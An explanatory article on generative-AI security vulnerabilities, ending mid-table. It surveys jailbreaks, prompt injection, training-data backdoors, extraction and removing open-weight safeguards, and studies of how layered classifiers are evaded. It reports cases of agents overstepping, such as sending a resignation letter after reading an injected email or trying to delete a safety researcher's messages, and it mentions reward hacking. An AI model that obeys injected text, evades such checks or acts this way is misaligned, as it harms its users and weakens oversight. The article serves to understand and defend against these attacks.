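# Security vulnerabilities in generative AI: weighing the potential for abuse against improving models

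## What counts as a vulnerability in a generative AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other material in response to instructions in ordinary language. Many of them, including chatbots, run on a large language model, which is a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. A developer adjusts these numbers by training the model on huge quantities of text until it can predict how a passage is likely to continue. A second round of training, on a much smaller set of examples, turns the model into something like an assistant, which answers questions and declines certain requests.

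A security vulnerability in a generative AI system is a reproducible way to make it act against the security interests of its developer or its user. Its abuse potential is the harm people could do by exploiting it, which depends on who can reach it and what they gain from it. A vulnerability can have little abuse potential. Getting a chatbot to reveal its developer's standing instructions is a well-known trick, but Anthropic publishes these instructions for its Claude models and does not count their exposure as a cybersecurity risk.

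### How an application handles a request

People seldom send text straight to a model. They use an application, which assembles the model's input on their behalf. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, takes the case of an assistant that books meetings. Simplified, and with the extra material that Saburov (2026), in *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models*, lists as common in such systems, the process runs like this:

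1. The user asks for a meeting with two colleagues.
2. The application places the developer's instructions (the system prompt) ahead of the request and adds a description of the available tools, such as a calendar.
3. It adds any other material the task calls for: the conversation so far, company documents, the text of a web page or an email.
4. The model receives all of this as a single stream of text and generates a continuation.
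5. If the continuation has the form of a request for a tool, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the stream and goes back to step 4. Otherwise it shows the continuation to the user as the reply.

Much of the trouble starts at step 4. Developers put markers between the parts of the stream, but the model takes in the markers along with everything else, and Rescorla notes that they are not enough to prevent confusion. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), arguing that a language model has no internal category for "instruction" or "data", only the next token (a word or a piece of one). If a company's assistant opens an email from a stranger, the model receives the stranger's words through the same channel as the company's rules.

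Developers add safeguards around this process. They train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who may use it, and review records of past use for signs of misuse. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's models, describes using several such layers together because none is a perfect defence alone.

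### The main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a school might install a homework helper that is supposed to give hints but never answers. A pupil rewrites the question as part of a story, and the helper writes out the full solution as a character's speech. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two weaknesses that hand-written jailbreaks exploit. The first is that safety training may not cover a form of input the model can process, such as a less common language. The second is that a request may bring the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, as the pupil's story does.

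In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them against the user's interest. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an assistant to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Rescorla cites a real case from 2025, in which a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 academic papers on a preprint server, aimed at any reviewer who let an AI system do the reviewing. It is unclear whether they worked. The stakes are higher when the assistant has tools, because the attacker can instruct it to send the user's emails to a stranger. NIST calls these attacks "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for a user who types instructions that override the developer's. The term "prompt injection" on its own is best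 kept for the indirect kind, where the user is usually the victim.

Poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from. In a mild example, the tools Nightshade and Glaze alter pictures to make them less useful for training image generators. A more worrying version is the backdoor, a word or phrase that changes the model's behaviour when somebody includes it in a request. NIST notes that a backdoor can act as a jailbreak for whoever knows the phrase. The attacker need not control much of the data. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 examples were enough. An attacker can also build the backdoor into a finished model and offer it to other developers, and researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further safety training.

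Extraction is the theft of information through a model's answers. Saburov recounts that in early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat revealed its system prompt, including the model's internal codename. That did little damage, but leaking private data can do more. Models memorise parts of their training text, and NIST reports that some have disclosed email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. According to NIST, larger models are more prone to exact reconstruction, so making a model more capable can make this flaw worse.

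Attackers can also target the model itself. Carlini and colleagues, whose work NIST describes, recovered part of the internal structure of commercial models by sending them queries. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation, and copy much of what the original model does without obtaining its parameters. Rescorla reports that one case, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, involved over 3 million exchanges.

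The remaining class concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever runs such a model can leave out the classifiers its developer would have placed around it, and can retrain it to undo the refusals. A novelist might do this to get a model to write coarse dialogue. Rescorla describes removing refusals as relatively straightforward, with minimal loss of the model's other abilities, and says that versions without refusals are already widely available. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted closed model, and NIST counts that route too.

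NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker must control, which may be only the queries, or else outside material that the model reads, part of the training data, or the model's parameters. Set against the five classes, this gives:

| Attack | Who carries it out | Who stands to lose | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People whom the output helps someone to harm; the developer | Ordinary use of the model |
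| Prompt injection | A third party | Usually the user | Control of something the model will read |
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose material ends up in the training set | Later users; the developer | Control of a small part of the data |
| Extraction | A user or a rival developer | People whose data the model holds; the developer | Ordinary use, sometimes in great volume |
| Removal of safeguards | Anyone who has the parameters | People whom the output helps someone to harm | The parameters, or a service for retraining |

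What a developer can do afterwards also depends on how people access the model. A company that hosts its own model can close an abusive account or add a classifier, but it can do neither for a copy on somebody else's computer, and it cannot recall the copy.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much blocked behaviour they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets through a request that classifiers block only as a precaution and that is very unlikely to cause harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker can reuse it for new requests.

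There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), published by a research nonprofit, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, instead grades scope on a scale in its draft rating scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, the scale runs from zero, for a jailbreak that works on one specific target, to three, for one that works without redesign across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

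A jailbreak can therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition and still be useless outside a single field. When a developer reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model, the claim means little unless readers know which definition of "universal" the searchers used and how hard they looked. A universal jailbreak also doesn't necessarily work on every model. NIST uses a separate term, "transferable", for attacks that carry over from one model to another.

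### How these flaws differ from software bugs

Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. A bug is an error in those rules, and an engineer who finds the faulty lines can rewrite them, release a patch and check that the old attack fails. A jailbreak exploits behaviour the model learned, so there are no faulty lines to find. Rescorla points out that even a model's designers cannot reliably predict what it will do with a new input, including one that closely resembles its training examples. Anthropic notes that no software is immune to vulnerabilities either, but accepts that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

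Experts disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles a software vulnerability. NIST likens the underlying flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection at the root by stopping the database from ever treating a user's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent because it doesn't distinguish between text and commands. Although the two flaws have a similar cause, a developer who takes the comparison at face value may wait for a complete fix when it would be safer to limit what a misled model can do.

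Chance also plays a larger part than in most software, because many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Kumari notes in *Explained* (2026) that a prompt that fails once may succeed when repeated or altered. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attack works. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, opened a public tracker of safety measurements in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, attackers with up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Both models are vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Even a 2.3% rate would matter to a service that handles millions of emails.

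Finally, an attack found on one model may also work on others. Programs generally share a bug because they share code, but language models from different companies can share a weakness without sharing code. NIST warns that attackers can develop an attack on an open-weight model, whose workings they can inspect, and then try it on a closed one. But transfer is far from certain. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two and none in the other two.

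### Attacks and unprompted errors

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. They state falsehoods and flatter their users, and Rescorla mentions an AI agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on safety. He classes such cases as safety problems and reserves "security" for cases where someone acts maliciously. By this definition, an assistant that empties a mailbox through its own error has a safety problem, while one that does so because a stranger's email contained hidden instructions has a vulnerability. The harm to the mailbox's owner is the same in both cases, and Rescorla traces both to the same unpredictability.

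It can be hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so users learn to rephrase or plead until they get an answer, and what they type may look like a jailbreak. Public test results can also group vulnerabilities with other failures. Gray Swan's tracker measures prompt injection alongside reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting a loophole in the grading without doing the work. Reward hacking needs no attacker, and a poor score on it is not evidence that outsiders can take control of the model.

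### What a finding leaves open

A researcher who can reproduce one of these flaws still has three questions to answer.

A patch permanently fixes most software bugs, but a change to a model's training or its classifiers may stop one version of an attack and leave similar versions working.

As Kumari points out, a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anybody has broken into a company. The damage depends on what the model can do, what the application lets it reach, and what the attacker could have managed without the model, which changes over time. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that discovers Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

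Someone who finds a software bug is usually expected to report it to the company that makes the software. It is less clear who should hear about a jailbreak, because it may work on several companies' models at once. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting one.

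## The view that vulnerabilities last however good models become

Developers regularly fix individual jailbreaks and prompt injections, but some security researchers expect these classes of vulnerability to persist in future models. They accept that some models are harder to attack than others and that safeguards stop many people, but they think a skilled and patient attacker will still find an input that works. In their view, anyone who builds or studies these systems should plan for this.

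### No boundary between instructions and data

The most direct argument is that developers can't fix prompt injection at its source if a language model has no internal categories for "instruction" and "data". They have to work around it by marking outside material as data, scanning it for hidden commands, or training models to prioritize the developer's instructions. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a command.

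David C prefers to compare prompt injection with a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Suppose an AI office assistant can open the payroll files. A stranger who cannot open them emails the assistant to ask for a copy, and the assistant attaches one to its reply. In ordinary software, engineers can fix a confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. He calls language models "inherently confusable", because they have no reliable way to make that check.

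He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. His argument is about current language models, so it would not apply to a new design that kept instructions and data apart. In the meantime, he suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

At least one leading developer agrees with much of this. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. The company compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and accepts that firm guarantees are difficult to give. In one of its tests, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent read the email and sent a resignation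 letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all users of the browser.

A company that sells such a product has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so the admission is fairly persuasive. But the comparison with scams also lowers the standard to which customers might hold the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that people can learn to recognise scams, whereas only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its agent. The user in OpenAI's test might never have opened the email that caused the trouble.

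OpenAI and David C agree that the flaw will probably last, but OpenAI is more optimistic about containing it. It expects to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do and making each one harder to carry out.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Defenders have to commit first: once a safeguard is in use, attackers can study its responses and design an attack that gets around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated 12 published defences. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

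The gap comes largely from how researchers had tested the defences. A common method is to collect attacks that worked on earlier models and run them against the new defence. This is quick and lets other researchers repeat the test, but it overstates safety. For example, a school might test its homework helper against 200 known tricks and find that it resists them all, but pupils will try other tricks and adapt them to how the helper responds.

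Developers often make the problem worse by building the defence with the same sort of attacks they test it on, so the test can overstate how well it works. In most uses of machine learning, good performance on familiar cases is still useful because most future cases will be familiar too, but attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues describe a defence with a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed list of attacks. On the same benchmark, an adaptive attack (one designed against that particular defence) succeeded 96% of the time.

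Even an adaptive test can miss many attacks that would work if it is fully automated. On a selection of the defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in every case. A test that finds no weakness therefore shows only that the testers could not break the defence with the time and computing power they had.

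Results also depend on the form of the test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single messages and with longer conversations. The two tests ranked the models differently, and Conley and Chang conclude that single-message results alone may be too weak a basis for security decisions. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the conclusion is plausible because a conversation lets an attacker react to a refusal.

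Before chatbots, researchers spent about a decade trying to protect image-recognition systems from pictures subtly altered to fool them. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that leading conferences had accepted. The same has now happened with language models, which is a reason to expect a newly announced defence to fail too.

However, Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could break each defence, and did not try to measure how difficult that was. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power who, in some tests, could also see a filter's confidence scores. They tested prompts, training methods, filters and hidden checks, but not the account bans and usage reviews that a company can add when it hosts its own model. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence that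 experts can get past these defences, but much weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do.

### A proof that some prompt exists

A better defence might still succeed where others have failed. But in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model retains any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. Their result gives reason to doubt that training alone can provide such a defence.

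They begin by giving every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it generates. They then treat the model, written P, as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. For example, a customer-service model may have learned from courteous letters and abusive forum posts. Further training makes α tiny, so ordinary customers get only courteous replies.

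A prompt changes the balance between P₋ and P₊. If a user types several sentences typical of an abusive forum, the model is continuing a text that is far more likely under P₋ than under P₊. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β, where β measures how sharply the two components differ. Because the odds grow exponentially, P₋ can come to dominate even when α is very small.

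Suppose P₋ has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is a negative number. The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists which brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any small margin ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

This result is discouraging because the length of the guaranteed prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If log(1/α) is 25, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about 2.9 sentences. At that value, α is roughly one in 72 billion. If further training made the bad component another million times rarer, the prompt would grow by only about 1.4 sentences.

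The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model really does divide into two components of this kind, and α is above zero.
- The two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes.
- The bad component behaves badly after any prompt.
- The score of the next sentence is an adequate measure of behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the first assumption, but leave it to future work to establish whether real models divide this way. The proof also covers only the model, not any classifiers a developer places around it.

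The usual reply is that an attacker still has to find the prompt, just as a thief with three tries at a safe's ten-digit code will almost certainly fail. Wolf and colleagues partly answer this by showing that, with one further assumption, most sufficiently long passages drawn from the bad component will work as prompts, so an attacker with access to that component would not need to search for long. In practice nobody can extract the component from a model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its output as prompts for the original, whose behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences.

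That method is practical for an open-weight model, which an attacker can copy and retrain. For a closed model, the attacker would need a good enough substitute, and the prompts would have to pass the developer's classifiers. The experiments also tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, rather than whether a model would explain how to make a weapon, which requires specialist knowledge as well as willingness. The theorem is a good reason to believe that refusal training hides a behaviour without deleting it, but it does not estimate the resources needed to attack a well-protected commercial model.

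The theorem would not apply if a developer reduced α to exactly zero by ensuring that the model never learns the behaviour. Developers could try to do this by removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to an international scientific assessment of AI safety, find some promise in this approach. It appears to work better for complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers struggle to find every harmful passage. Removal is also unattractive when an ability has legitimate uses. For example, a model that knows nothing about software flaws could not help an attacker exploit them, but it would also program poorly.

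### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Training data can also introduce flaws. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model, which would make larger models safer because they are trained on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

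They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

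The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model at the standard ratio, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model in this study, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Writing 250 documents is far easier, and a larger training set gives an attacker more places to put them.

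Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern at a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made the model comply with these requests whenever the trigger phrase was present. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect, while the number of poisoned examples mattered much more.

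The study has important limits. It tested only simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a working product, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

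In a poisoning attack, the attacker also has to act first by choosing the documents, and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues mention this as a reason for publishing, since a warning helps defenders more than attackers. The study supports the claim that larger models are still vulnerable to poisoning, but it does not show that developers cannot detect it.

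### Repeated attempts

An attacker does not need a method that works every time. Bengio and colleagues present developers' own figures for prompt injection against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell over that period, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

A low success rate on each attempt is enough to produce this result. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

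1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 6.7% and n at 10, this gives 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The 6.7% was not measured, but calculated from the reported figure by assuming that the attempts were independent. On that assumption, a model could resist more than 93% of attempts and still fail about half the time against someone who tried ten times. The table gives the results for some lower rates.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
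|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |

Reducing the rate from 6.7% to 0.1% is a substantial improvement, because an attacker then needs about 70 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. But someone who sends thousands of fraudulent emails may hardly notice the extra work. Gray Swan reported a rate of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If that is the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks succeeds, each attack succeeds about 0.16% of the time, and an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after roughly 450 attacks.

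Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate may be higher or lower than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. But some tasks may be much easier to attack than others. If the first attempt succeeds on half the tasks in a test and no attempt ever succeeds on the rest, the success rate after ten attempts is also 50%, and a thousand more would not raise it. A single figure for ten attempts does not show which case applies, so testers need to report how the rate changes with more attempts.

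Attackers who try repeatedly also risk being detected. David C notes that they will probably have to refine their methods, and that a company that logs failed tool calls may detect them while they are still practising. A fraudster who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies is harder to catch, because each company would log only one failure.

### Flaws that remain in copies

Even a complete fix would not reach every model already in circulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update, and products built on the model inherit its flaws. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but determined people can find a copy elsewhere or use one they have already saved.

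Lasting flaws in open-weight models would matter less if these models were far behind the best closed ones, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A flaw can last because nobody knows how to remove it or because nobody can reach every copy of the model that contains it. Better research could help with the first problem but would do little about the second for models that people have already downloaded.

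### What the view asks of research

People who hold this view want researchers to treat whole classes of flaw as permanent, much as building designers assume that a fire will start one day. Rescorla describes the current best practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. He also considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, since they can turn to open ones, so he would focus on the consequences of that misuse.

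On this view, another jailbreak of a familiar kind adds little if everyone already expects such jailbreaks to exist. Researchers learn more from finding a new class of flaw, or from measuring how attackers' success grows with the time and money they spend. They also learn more from attacks on complete systems, because a misled model does less harm if the surrounding software restricts its actions.

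On this view, abuse also matters more as models become more capable. Prompt injection in a program that only summarises web pages may produce a misleading summary. OpenAI warns that it could make a browser agent forward private emails, send money or delete files. David C's rule of thumb is that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A model can therefore become more dangerous even as it becomes more secure. If a new agent is ten times harder to hijack, but a successful hijack does a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm from each attempt rises tenfold.

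More capable models can help attackers as well. OpenAI built its automated attacker from its own leading models and expects the attacker to improve as those models do. The attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, but criminals can also use better models to look for flaws.

David C uses the history of SQL injection to show the harm that delay could cause. By about 2010, databases were a core part of many websites, but few of those sites had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins followed before safer defaults made the attack rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies now build generative AI into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection, and this time there may be no complete fix.

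This view offers little help in deciding which flaws matter more. If every model is vulnerable, calling a particular model vulnerable conveys very little. A model that fails after ten attempts and one that fails after ten thousand are both vulnerable, but a fraudster might find only the first worth attacking.

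## The view that better safeguards can make abuse too costly

Many people who build safeguards accept that someone can always get past them, so they aim to make an attack take more effort and money than it is worth. This can deter most attackers, who are short of the time, money and accounts needed to make ten thousand attempts. Similarly, any safe can be opened eventually, but few burglars will spend all night on one that holds only a few rings.

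Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible", but says the classifiers on its own models make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Researchers can check such a claim by counting the hours and attempts an attack takes.

### What each layer catches and misses

The usual approach is to put several safeguards between the attacker and the harmful output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) uses the "Swiss cheese" model from the study of accidents, in which every slice has holes but nothing gets through unless the holes line up.

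Refusal training, the first layer of protection, stops people who ask openly for something harmful but does much less against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no other protection, the model refused only 14% of them. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the model would probably have refused ordinary misuse more often.

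An input classifier checks the request, while an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The trade news site SecurityWeek reports that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable these classifiers, because they are separate from the model. Classifiers can miss harmful material in an unfamiliar form, such as a reply written in code words, and they have trouble with a plan split into many harmless-looking requests. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents.

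Account monitoring can detect such patterns because it covers many conversations, and the developer can then close the account. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude check a large share of its conversations for signs of harm right after replying. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these checks catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

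The system flags conversations for review instead of blocking them, probably because of false positives. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the system wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it would catch 78 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Investigators can narrow that list down, but almost everyone banned automatically would be innocent.

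Monitoring often comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and a banned user may return under another name. Monitoring also depends on records, and Anthropic has agreed not to keep any conversations from some business customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 the company began a public trial of a system that looks for misuse across these customers' requests while the data stays in their own cloud storage.

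The last layer is to check who users are and give more freedom to those with a good reason to need it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Defense Access allows malware analysis and similar work by people protecting systems they own or maintain.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test.
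- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because the benchmark measures hacking ability, these results show that the settings work on undisguised requests, but not how well they would resist a jailbreak.

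Identity checks cannot reveal what a verified person intends to do, and they do not help if a criminal steals that person's account. Staff and contractors can be a weak point too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

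Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company reserved for selected organisations because Mythos 5 is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. To release Fable 5 more widely, Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked, low-risk requests a safety margin.

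The margin makes a jailbreak less useful. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 (safe) to 100 (harmful), and a certain disguise lowers the score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 80, a dangerous request that would have scored 90 now scores 70 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 40, the disguised request is still blocked. The disguise now works only for requests that would have scored between 40 and 60, most of which are harmless. A disguise that lowered scores by 60 points would get the dangerous request past both thresholds, so the margin gives less protection against a powerful jailbreak.

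Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" work is useful to both attackers and defenders, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
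| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, security training | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The second category is the hardest to police from text alone, because a burglar and a hired security tester may type the same words. They differ in who they are and whose permission they have, and tiered access is meant to supply that information.

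Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they were, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At the end of June, Anthropic said that the jailbreaks reported so far had worked only on marginal or borderline requests. By then it had also added a classifier to block one reported technique, which caused more false positives in routine programming.

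### Constitutional classifiers

The most detailed public evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's work on classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they expected a novice to need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making such a weapon. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to a novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

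They built the classifiers in four steps:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for instance, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model generates many example requests and replies for each item on the list.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
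4. The researchers train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs, adding harmless material to keep false positives down.

If a new threat appears, the researchers can revise the list and generate new examples.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, although some extracted harmful information. Sharma and colleagues report that one apparent success came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

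The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version reduced the success rate of the 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation required and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight forbidden questions. The system held for five days. Over the next two, four of the 339 participants got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

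Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker has no seven-day deadline.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that followed further testing. Attackers had got past the older design by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer. That design checked the request and the reply with separate classifiers, so the researchers replaced them with a single classifier that checks the reply together with the request. The new classifier was more robust but needed 50% more computing.

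To reduce the compute required, the researchers added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because it does not refuse anything itself. In the final version, this stage is a "probe", a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

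The table compares the four designs. A serious flaw here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts per flaw | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 53,000 | 0.073% |
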